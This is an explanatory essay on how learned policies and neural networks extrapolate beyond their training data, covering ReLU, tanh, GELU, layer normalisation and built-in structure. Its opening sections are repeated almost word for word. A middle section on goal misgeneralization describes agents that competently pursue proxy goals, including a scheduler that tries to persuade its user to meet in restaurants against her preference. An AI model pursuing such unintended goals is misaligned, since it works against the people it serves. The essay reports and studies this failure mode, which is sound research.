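# How learned policies behave far from their training data, and what this predicts about goal misgeneralization

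## Policies, training data and two ways to fail outside it

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A thermostat follows a simple policy of switching the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature. In modern machine learning, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Its input might be a camera image, and its output might be a steering angle or a score for each button of a game controller. Training adjusts those numbers using a finite set of situations. Eventually the agent encounters a situation unlike any in that set, and the network still returns an action, because a function returns a value for every input it accepts. It is still partly an open question how well anyone can predict that action, including whether it will be useless or skilful but wrong.

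The simplest networks pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, write this as

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad f(x) = \alpha^{\top} h^{(L)} + \beta,$$

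where $x$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are weights and biases, $\phi$ is the activation, and the last formula turns the final layer into an output. Two activations matter most here. ReLU, $\phi(u) = \max(0, u)$, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so it can grow without limit. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for large inputs. Inside the range of the training data the choice makes little difference, since a big enough network of either kind can approximate any reasonable function. Outside that range it makes a good deal.

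There are two common ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, the designer collects records that pair observations with an expert's actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's actions are from the expert's. In reinforcement learning (RL), the designer instead supplies a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which scores taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent tries different actions, and the algorithm makes those that led to more reward more probable. Both methods produce weights that scored well in the situations encountered during training, but the trained network need not contain any description of the task.

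A policy also differs from an image classifier in that its actions affect its later inputs, which engineers call a closed loop. Its own actions can therefore lead it into situations unlike those in its training data, even if the environment hasn't changed.

### Three meanings of "outside the data"

Researchers have argued for years about whether neural networks can extrapolate, and some of the argument is about the word.

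In one sense, an input is outside the training data if it lies outside the training support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation error as the average loss on inputs outside that set. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, give the example of a robot that learns to reach goals inside one block of space and then faces goals in another. They distinguish this from a milder shift in which the same inputs appear at different frequencies, where guarantees exist as long as no input becomes too much more common than it was in training. They also identify a special case in which every part of an input is familiar and only the combination is new. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, so a camel in a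 meadow lies outside the support, even though camels and meadows may each be familiar.

Another meaning is geometric and uses the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest, so "outside the hull" matches what most people mean by extrapolating a graph.

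The third meaning is statistical, and counts an input as unfamiliar when it is improbable under the training distribution. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine learning for simulating atoms, describes ways to estimate how densely the training points lie around a new input, based for instance on the volume that its nearest neighbours occupy. Unfamiliarity in this sense is a matter of degree, while the other two meanings give a yes or no. An input can also be very improbable and still be inside the support. A normal distribution can in principle produce any number, so its support includes a value fifty standard deviations from the mean, even though no training set will ever contain one.

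The hull is close to useless for realistic inputs, although it looks like the cleanest of these. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) builds on an older theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to zero if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to one if $N$ is above it. At $d = 100$ the threshold is already about eleven trillion points, and a small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions. A point lies outside the hull if it extends further than all the training points in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has many directions.

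The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal representations of a standard image network and kept only some of the 512 dimensions. With ten dimensions, 90 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With thirty, the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for two collections of photographs. Nearly every input is "extrapolation" in this sense, yet networks classify such test images well.

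Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the conclusion that networks always extrapolate. Compressing the activity of a network's last hidden layer to four or eight numbers barely reduced accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. With sixteen numbers, about half did, which allowed a direct comparison. Distance to the nearest training example predicted misclassification more reliably than hull membership did. The networks were small and the tasks easy (digits and tiny photographs), but the two papers largely agree that, in practice, the hull is the wrong thing to look at. The hull also contains images unlike real photographs. The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs is inside it by definition, but looks like a double exposure, which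 an ordinary camera would almost never produce.

Whether an input lies within the support of the training data depends on how one describes the input. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, set up more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group missing from its training data, such as all compounds of one chemical element. Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a graph-based network explained over 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests that left out an element. In the space of features the models used, most of the left-out materials were in regions that the training data covered well. The tests that models did fail, including those that left out hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen, mostly involved materials outside those regions. On these tests, more data or longer training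 helped little and sometimes made predictions worse.

It seems best to reserve "extrapolation" for a trained network's outputs on inputs outside its training support, and to use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) more loosely for inputs that are improbable or impossible under the training distribution. Evaluating a claim that a test is OOD still requires checking which representation of the inputs the claim is based on.

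### Why the data cannot settle the answer

Even when a network fits its training data perfectly, the data do not determine what it should output outside their support. This is a matter of logic more than of any weakness in neural networks. If a function fits the data, adding a second function that is zero everywhere on the training window and arbitrary beyond it produces a sum that fits exactly as well. Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason.

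One might reply that such a function is contrived. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a natural pair. One is $\sin(x)$. The other is its ninth-order Taylor polynomial,

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!},$$

the standard approximation from a calculus course. On the window $[-\pi, \pi]$ the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007. At $x = 2\pi$ the sine is back at zero and the polynomial is near 12; at $3\pi$ the sine is zero again and the polynomial is near 796.

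Noise-free measurements could still tell this pair apart, but noisy ones can't do so reliably. Suppose two candidates differ by a root-mean-square amount $\varepsilon$ on the window, and we have $n$ samples with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can identify the true candidate, whichever of the two it is, with probability above $\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon / 2\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, with a hundred samples and noise of 0.1, the bound is about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Cross-validation, which holds back some data to check a model, is subject to the same bound because the held-back data come from the same window.

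When several functions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data must determine which one the network learns. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on noise-free samples of $\sin x$. Its error was 0.3% on the training window and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They then trained an identical network with the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ as input instead of $x$, and its error was 0.3% on both intervals. The new input includes the answer, $\sin x$, but the training window also covers the whole unit circle in these coordinates, so the test inputs are no longer outside the support.

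Assumptions about the target can also support guarantees outside the training data. Two holomorphic functions (roughly, functions so smooth that a power series describes them around every point) that agree exactly on an interval must agree everywhere they are both defined, so one cannot add a piece that is zero on the window and nonzero elsewhere. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) uses this property to prove that, for suitable holomorphic targets with many inputs, the error outside the training region shrinks steadily as the number of samples grows, even when every test point lies outside the support. The smoothness of the target determines how far outside the region the guarantee extends. The result covers polynomials and specially constructed families of tanh networks, and its natural applications are in physics and engineering. I would not rely on it for policies,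 because there is little reason to think that the right action varies so smoothly with the pixels of a camera image.

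## Policies, training data and two ways to fail outside it

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. A thermostat has a simple policy of switching the heating on when the room is colder than the set temperature. In modern machine learning, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Its input might be a camera image, and its output might be a steering angle or a score for each button of a game controller. Training adjusts those numbers using a finite set of situations. The network eventually encounters a situation unlike any of them, and it still returns an action, because a function returns a value for every input it accepts. It is still partly an open question how well anyone can predict that action, including whether it will be useless or will skilfully pursue the wrong goal.

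The simplest networks pass their input through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, write this as

$$h^{(0)} = x, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = \phi\big(W^{(\ell)} h^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad f(x) = \alpha^{\top} h^{(L)} + \beta,$$

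where $x$ is the input, $W$ and $b$ are weights and biases, $\phi$ is the activation, and the last formula turns the final layer into an output. Two activations are especially common. ReLU, $\phi(u) = \max(0, u)$, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero, so it can grow without limit. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for large inputs. Inside the range of the training data the choice often makes little difference, since a big enough network of either kind can approximate any reasonable function. Outside that range it makes a good deal.

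Two common ways to train a policy are imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL). In imitation learning, the designer collects records that each pair an observation with the action an expert took, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's actions are from the expert's. In RL, the designer instead supplies a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which scores taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$. The agent tries different actions, and the algorithm makes those that led to more reward more probable. Both methods produce weights that performed well in the situations covered by training, but the trained network need not contain any description of the task.

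A policy also differs from a model such as an image classifier in that its actions determine its later inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop. Because of it, a policy's own actions can lead it into situations unlike its training data, even if nothing else changes its environment.

### Three meanings of "outside the data"

Researchers have argued for years about whether neural networks can extrapolate, and some of the argument is about the word.

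In one sense, an input is outside the training data when it lies outside the training support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as the average loss on inputs drawn from outside that set. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that learns to reach goals in one block of space and then faces goals in another. It distinguishes this from a milder shift in which the same inputs appear with different frequencies, where guarantees exist as long as no input becomes too much more common than it was in training. It also identifies a special case of out-of-support inputs, in which every part of the input is familiar and only the combination is new. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which every camel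 stands in a desert. A camel in a meadow is then outside the support, even if the collection contains many camels and many meadows.

In another, geometric sense, a point is outside the training data if it lies outside the data's convex hull. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all, or equivalently the set of all their weighted averages. For points on a line, it is the interval from the smallest to the largest, so going outside the hull matches what most people mean by extrapolating a graph.

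In the third, statistical meaning, an input is unfamiliar when it is improbable under the training distribution. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (Grasselli, Chong and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine learning for simulating atoms, describes ways to estimate how densely the training points lie around a new input, for instance from the volume that its nearest neighbours occupy. Unfamiliarity in this sense is a matter of degree, whereas the other two meanings give a yes or no. An input can also be very improbable and still be inside the distribution's support. A normal distribution can produce any number, so a value fifty standard deviations from the mean is inside its support, even though no training set will ever contain one.

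The hull is close to useless for realistic inputs, although it looks like the cleanest of these. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from an older theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to zero if $N$ is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to one if $N$ is above it. At $d = 100$ the threshold is already about eleven trillion points, and a small 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions. The threshold grows so quickly because a point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in even one direction, and a high-dimensional space has a great many directions.

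The same is true of real images. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal representations of a standard image network and kept only some of the 512 dimensions. With ten dimensions, 90 to 95% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, depending on the dataset. With thirty, only 14% of handwritten digits did, and 1% or less of the images in two collections of photographs. Nearly every input is "extrapolation" in this sense, yet networks still classify such test images well.

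*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the conclusion that networks therefore extrapolate all the time. Compressing the activity of a network's last hidden layer to four or eight numbers barely reduced accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test images lay inside the hull of the training data. With sixteen numbers, about half did, so the paper could compare images inside and outside the hull. Distance to the nearest training example predicted misclassification more reliably than hull membership did. The networks were small and the tasks easy (digits and tiny photographs), but the two papers largely agree that, in practice, the hull is the wrong thing to look at. The hull also includes images unlike real photographs. The pixel-by-pixel average of two training photographs is inside it by definition, but that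 average is a double exposure that an ordinary camera would almost never produce.

Whether an input lies within the training data's support depends on how the input is described. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 tests in which a model had to predict properties of materials from a group missing from its training data, such as all compounds of one chemical element. Most of the tests were easy. On one database, a graph-based network explained over 95% of the variance in 85% of the tests that left out an element. Most of the "new" materials were in regions of the models' feature space that the training data covered well. The tests that went badly mainly involved materials outside those regions, where more data or longer training helped little and sometimes hurt.

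So it seems best to reserve "extrapolation" for a trained network's outputs on inputs outside its training support, and to use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) more loosely for inputs that are improbable or impossible under the training distribution. Evaluating a claim that a test is OOD still requires checking which representation the claim is based on.

### Why the data cannot settle the answer

Even when a network fits its training data perfectly, the data do not determine what it should output outside their support. This is more a matter of logic than a weakness of neural networks. Given any function that fits the data, adding a second function that is zero on the training window and arbitrary beyond it produces another function that fits equally well. Dakhmouche and Gorji call extrapolation ill-posed for this reason.

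One might reply that such a function is contrived. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a more natural pair. One is $\sin(x)$. The other is its ninth-order Taylor polynomial,

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!},$$

the standard approximation from a calculus course. On the window $[-\pi, \pi]$ the two curves never differ by more than about 0.007. At $x = 2\pi$ the sine is back at zero and the polynomial is near 12; at $3\pi$ the sine is zero again and the polynomial is near 796.

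Noise-free measurements could still distinguish this pair, but noise can prevent this. Suppose two candidates differ by a root-mean-square amount $\varepsilon$ on the window, and we have $n$ samples with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can identify the true candidate, whichever it is, with probability above $\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon / 2\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and its polynomial, with a hundred samples and noise of 0.1, the bound is about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. Cross-validation, which holds back some data to check a model, is subject to the same bound because the held-back data come from the same window.

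When several functions fit the training data equally well, something other than the data has to determine which one the network learns. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network with five hidden layers on clean samples of the sine. Its error was 0.3% on the training window and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. They then trained an identical network on the pair $(\sin x, \cos x)$ in place of $x$, and its error was 0.3% in both places. This change builds the answer into the input, but it also brings the test inputs inside the support of the training data, because the training window covers the whole circle in the new coordinates.

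Assumptions about the target function can also support guarantees outside the training data. If two holomorphic functions (roughly, functions so smooth that a power series describes them around every point) agree exactly on an interval, they must agree on any larger interval where both remain holomorphic. This rules out adding a piece that is zero on the window. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) prove in *Into the danger zone* that, for suitable holomorphic functions of many variables, the error outside the training region shrinks steadily as the number of samples grows, even when every test point lies outside the support. The smoothness of the target limits how far out one may go. The result covers polynomials and specially constructed families of tanh networks, and its natural applications are in physics and engineering. It is much less useful for policies, since there is little reason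 to think that the right action varies so smoothly with the pixels of a camera image.

### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a policy network's weights that both perform well in training but behave differently in the test. Which one training produces depends on the inductive biases of the architecture and the algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the random starting weights.

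A policy can fail outside its training data in two ways. In a capability failure, the agent stops acting competently. For example, an assistant that arranges Alice's social life might have only handled dates with the month first. If Alice moves to a country that puts the day first, the assistant might start booking tables for evenings that have already passed, which serves no recognizable goal.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduler trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when Alice always met her friends in restaurants. When the pandemic arrives, Alice prefers video calls, but the scheduler still competently reserves tables and even tries to persuade her to go. It has learned the proxy goal of booking a restaurant. Pursuing that goal earned about as much reward throughout training as booking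 what Alice prefers, but the two goals differ outside training. The training feedback was correct, which distinguishes this failure from cases where the designer specified the wrong reward. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right learned to run right and often skipped a coin placed elsewhere.

The definitions of goal misgeneralization concern an agent's behaviour rather than its inner life. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of what an agent did, its trajectory $\tau$. One treats it as an agent optimising some reward function, and averages over the possible reward functions to get a probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$. The other treats it as a device following some fixed rule with no goal, which gives $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$. A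 policy misgeneralizes its goal when it earns low reward in the new environment and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would bring out the ability. They offer this notion of capability as provisional, and it is probably the least precise part of the definition.

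The distinction matters because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do harm, whereas one that has broken down mostly achieves nothing. The two failures also have different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned model of how the world responds and a learned estimate of reward. Improving the model of the world should reduce capability failures, but if the reward estimate is biased, it may only make the policy better at reaching the wrong goal.

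The indistinguishability argument shows that both failures are possible but gives no way to predict either. Predicting them requires knowing how a network actually extrapolates, and the sine experiment suggests that the forms a person would guess may be wrong. The tanh network trained on plain $x$ followed neither the sine nor the polynomial. Its error against the polynomial was 100.6%, roughly what an output of zero would give. By contrast, an agent that misgeneralizes its goal does settle on a coherent alternative. It is therefore far from obvious whether the form of extrapolation can be used to predict that an agent's skills will carry over while its goal does not. Another question is whether amortised systems, which learned a direct mapping from situations to answers, fail more gracefully in unfamiliar conditions than planners, which search for a high-scoring course of action at the moment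 of decision.

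## What a network computes as its inputs grow beyond the training range

How a network extrapolates depends heavily on its activation function, and for ReLU networks one can work out the long-range behaviour by hand.

### Why the last piece of a ReLU network goes on forever

A ReLU unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. Fix an input $x$ and record the states of the units in layer $\ell$ in a diagonal matrix $D^{(\ell)}$, with a one for every unit that is on and a zero for every unit that is off. For this input, multiplying by $D^{(\ell)}$ has the same effect as applying the activation, so the network becomes

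$$f(x) = \alpha^{\top} D^{(L)}\Big(W^{(L)} \cdots D^{(1)}\big(W^{(1)}x + b^{(1)}\big) \cdots + b^{(L)}\Big) + \beta.$$

If $x$ moves so little that no unit changes state, the matrices stay the same. The expression is then a chain of fixed multiplications and additions, which simplifies to $f(x) = w^{\top}x + c$. The function is therefore affine in that region, and its slope changes only where some unit switches.

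In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) use this structure to work out how a network behaves far from its training data. Once the states of the earlier layers are fixed, each unit is on when $x$ satisfies a linear inequality, so the inputs that share a pattern of states form a convex region with flat sides. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, and therefore finitely many regions. A straight line that leaves a convex region can't re-enter it, so a ray from the origin crosses finitely many boundaries and then stays in a single region forever. After the last boundary, the output changes at a constant rate along the ray. Convolutions, skip connections and max pooling don't affect the argument, since they are also linear or piecewise linear.

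Suppose a ReLU network fits $x^2$ on $[-2, 2]$, and its last piece runs from $x = 1$ to $x = 2$. That piece joins the points $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$, so it is the line $3x - 2$. At $x = 10$ the network predicts 28, but the true value is 100. More units and more data from the same range would shorten the last piece and bring its slope closer to 4, the slope of the parabola at $x = 2$, but this would raise the prediction at $x = 10$ only to about 36.

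### How soon the function becomes straight

The region argument leaves open where the last boundary lies. If it were a million times further out than the data, the eventual straight line would be a curiosity. Xu and colleagues address this with a theorem about networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and squared loss, in what theorists call the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. There the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights, and trains by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, a simpler method whose prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

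$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\,\Theta(x, x_i),$$

where the architecture fixes the similarity function $\Theta$ and the training labels help to set the weights $c_i$. Under these assumptions, every direction $v$ has a constant slope $s_v$ such that

$$\left|\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv)}{h} - s_v\right| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\right).$$

At ten times the distance, the bound on how much the slope can still differ from its final value is ten times smaller.

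The rate comes from how rarely units switch on or off far from the origin. At the input $tv$, whether a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$ is on depends on the sign of $t\,(w \cdot v) + b$. This sign changes between $t$ and $t + h$ only if $w \cdot v$ falls in a window whose width is proportional to $h/t^2$. Each unit that switches can have an effect proportional to the size of the input, about $t$, so together these units change the output by something like $h/t$.

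Real networks are finite, often deeper, and trained in large steps, so the experiments matter as much as the theorem. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on quadratics, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, varying the width, learning rate, batch size and initialisation, for over 2,000 combinations. For each, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded the output from the edge of the training data to about ten training ranges beyond it, and fitted a straight line. More than 96% of the fits had an $R^2$, the share of variance that the line explains, above 0.99. (This appears as "always" in the paper's main text.) An $R^2$ of 0.99 is a less strict test than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to $x^2$ between 1 and 11 gets about 0.96. Still, the fits and the plotted curves together are good evidence that the output of an ordinary ReLU network becomes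 nearly linear along a given direction not far outside the training data.

Beyond the training range, a ReLU network can therefore only match targets that are nearly linear along lines from the origin. The sum of absolute values $|x_1| + \dots + |x_d|$ is one such target, and with suitable settings the networks continued it correctly. They failed on the quadratics, cosines and square roots.

Even when the target is linear, whether a ReLU network extrapolates correctly depends on its training data. Ordinary linear regression in $d$ dimensions recovers a linear function from $d$ independent examples. Xu and colleagues prove that the infinitely wide network equals the target everywhere if it is trained on $2d$ examples consisting of $d$ perpendicular vectors and their negatives. It needs both signs because a ReLU unit is active on only one side of its boundary, so examples on one side do little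 to constrain the units that respond on the other. For randomly drawn data, they prove that the network converges to the linear target as examples accumulate if the training support has a connected part that meets every direction from the origin, as a cube centred on the origin does. When they held one input at 0.1 throughout training, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, errors outside the training data rose sharply. This coverage condition is quite demanding, since a policy's training data might easily include only forward speeds, or one camera height.

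### Confidence far from the data

A classifier can become almost certain of its answer far from its training data. The network gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns the scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities $e^{f_k}/\sum_r e^{f_r}$, which depend only on the differences between scores. Far out along a direction, each score changes linearly with the distance $t$, so the gap between two scores with different slopes grows without limit. The probability of the class whose score has the largest slope therefore approaches one. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence. Ten times further out, ignoring the constant terms, the gap is 20 and the other class's probability is about two in a billion.

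Hein and colleagues prove this for almost every direction, on the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in any region. To measure how far one has to go, they took images of random noise and multiplied all the pixel values by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident of some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28.1 for one trained on house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two trained on collections of small photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values above the permitted range, but after the researchers clipped the values back into range, each of the four networks was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

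Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to calibrate a classifier, only postpones the effect to larger inputs. Training against it works better, though unevenly. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, searched near each one for the variant that made the network most confident, and penalised that confidence. For digits, the factor by which inputs had to be scaled to get high confidence rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$. For one of the photograph collections it stayed at 9.9, although none of the scaled images still got high confidence after clipping.

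Not every classifier is highly confident far from its training data. In a radial basis function network, each unit's output is largest near a stored example and fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every class score approaches zero, so the softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. ReLU units don't measure distance from stored examples, so a high probability far from the data may reflect little more than the size of the input.

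### Saturating and smooth activations

The output of a tanh network levels off for large inputs, as the output of each unit does. In *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) prove that a tanh network of any fixed depth approaches a constant along each direction, just as a ReLU network approaches a straight line. Dakhmouche and Gorji add that a tanh network with a single input does so exponentially fast. But the speed depends on the learned weights, so the output may not level off right at the edge of the training data.

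In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 64 hidden sigmoid units on $x^2$ over $[-3, 3]$. The sigmoid is a close relative of tanh. The target is 9 at both ends of that interval, but the network's output kept rising beyond them and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Rocha and colleagues describe the error as bounded, but only the output is, since $x^2$ minus a constant still grows without limit. In the earlier example, a tanh network that levelled off at 6 would be further from the true value at $x = 10$ than the ReLU network, which outputs 28. At $x = 1000$, the tanh network would still output 6, while the ReLU network would output 2,998. If the output sets a motor's voltage, an output that levels off may be much easier to tolerate than one that keeps growing.

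Many current language models use smooth activations such as GELU, which multiplies its input $u$ by $\Phi(u)$, the cumulative normal distribution. One GELU unit rises like a straight line on one side and falls to zero on the other, so one might expect a GELU network to grow in one direction and flatten in the other. It generally grows in both. A unit with a positive input weight grows to the right and a unit with a negative weight grows to the left, and a network that fits a symmetric curve normally has both. The simplest case is a pair of mirror-image units,

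$$x\,\Phi(x) + (-x)\,\Phi(-x) = x\,\operatorname{erf}\!\big(x/\sqrt{2}\big),$$

which approaches $|x|$ on either side, since the error function erf tends to $\pm 1$.

Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 units on $x^2$ over the same interval. After training, 34 units had positive weights and 30 had negative ones. The slopes in the two tails were $+5.50$ and $-5.93$. At $x = 200$ and $x = -200$ the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the target is 40,000. They repeated the test on networks with 4 to 128 units, and the outputs of 14 of 15 grew on both sides. The exception fit poorly and had ended up with only positive weights. These results should not be very surprising, because the proof by Ziyin and colleagues carries over to continuous activations that approach ReLU for large inputs, such as GELU. GELU differs from ReLU mainly near zero, where it has a smooth curve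 instead of a corner.

### What a single normalisation layer changes

Layer normalisation takes the numbers in one layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change the result, so normalisation removes most of the effect of a very large input's size but keeps its direction. A normalised list of $n$ numbers also has a fixed length, $\sqrt{n}$. If every signal in the network has to pass through such a layer, the later layers only receive inputs from a bounded set, so for any given weights their output is bounded too, though it could still be very large.

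*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) again studies infinitely wide, fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations, trained to convergence. For networks without normalisation, the paper constructs a finite training set for which the expected output, averaged over random starting weights, has no upper limit as the input varies. If the network has at least one normalisation layer, anywhere in the network, then for any training set the expected output has a finite bound that holds for every input. The proof uses the kernel formula above. Normalisation bounds the similarity $\Theta(x, x_i)$, so the expected output is a sum of finitely many bounded terms with fixed coefficients, which is bounded.

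The bound may be loose, because it has to hold for the worst possible dataset and grows with the number of examples. The bound also depends on how training picks the weights. Ziomek and colleagues show that some networks with normalisation layers can fit the training data perfectly with weights that give arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

Small networks behaved much as the theory predicts. With two hidden layers of 128 units, trained on a sine, a straight line and a parabola, the plain ReLU networks continued whatever trend they had at the edge of the data. The normalised ones soon levelled off, and the position of the normalisation made little difference. In a more realistic test, Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. On held-out small proteins, all the models had an $R^2$ between 0.58 and 0.61.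 On larger proteins, the normalised networks scored 0.50, against 0.31 for the plain network and 0.27 for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The normalised networks seem to have done better than the plain one mostly because they made fewer extreme predictions.

Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded answer need not be correct. On the straight-line target, levelling off was wrong and the plain network was right. But layer normalisation is already very common, so the result does undercut the popular picture in which neural networks' outputs explode as soon as inputs leave the training data.

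### Building in the right structure

A network's activation function and normalisation determine how it extrapolates by default. To extrapolate a curved target correctly, the network needs some of the curve built into its inputs or architecture, so that the trained part has a simpler function to learn.

The coordinates $(\sin x, \cos x)$ did this for the sine wave by bringing the test inputs inside the training support. Aguilar and colleagues also tried a case where that is impossible. They trained models on noisy samples of $x^2$ between 1 and 2 and tested them between 2 and 10. A neural network trained on the raw numbers had an error of 85.1%. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns the target into the straight line $\log y = 2 \log x$, and ordinary least squares then had an error of 3.2%. A neural network given the same logarithms still had an error of 83.3%. The logarithm brings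 the test inputs closer to the training inputs, but they are still outside the training range, as training covers 0 to 0.69 and testing covers 0.69 to 2.30. The model therefore still has to extend a line beyond its training data, which least squares does by construction.

TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables of data, shows the same split. With its weights unchanged, its error on the sine fell from 226.2% to 0.1% when it received sine and cosine columns. On $x^2$, its error was still 85.4% with logarithms. Someone also has to choose the coordinates. An exponential curve that passes through the same points at $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ fits those noisy samples about as well as $x^2$ does. Coordinates suited to the exponential gave errors above 9,999% when the true function was $x^2$.

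Structure can also go into the architecture. Xu and colleagues explain in this way why graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a network of points, can find shortest paths on graphs larger than those in training. A classic algorithm for the problem repeats the update

$$d_k(u) = \min_{v}\big[d_{k-1}(v) + w(v,u)\big],$$

where $d_k(u)$ is the shortest distance to node $u$ in at most $k$ steps, $v$ ranges over its neighbours and $w(v,u)$ is the length of the connecting edge. If the architecture takes the minimum itself, the trained part only has to learn to add two numbers, which is linear and so within reach of a ReLU network outside its data. If the architecture sums over neighbours, as is more usual, the trained part has to imitate the minimum, and it fails once the numbers leave the training range. In the experiments, both versions did well inside the training distribution,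 and only the version with the minimum did well outside it.

They made a similar change to the inputs for bodies moving under gravity. For each pair of bodies, they replaced a zero with $m_v(x_v - x_u)/\lVert x_u - x_v\rVert^3$, the term from Newton's law. This term adds no information beyond the masses and positions already provided, but it does the nonlinear part of the calculation in advance. Predictions for unseen masses and distances improved.

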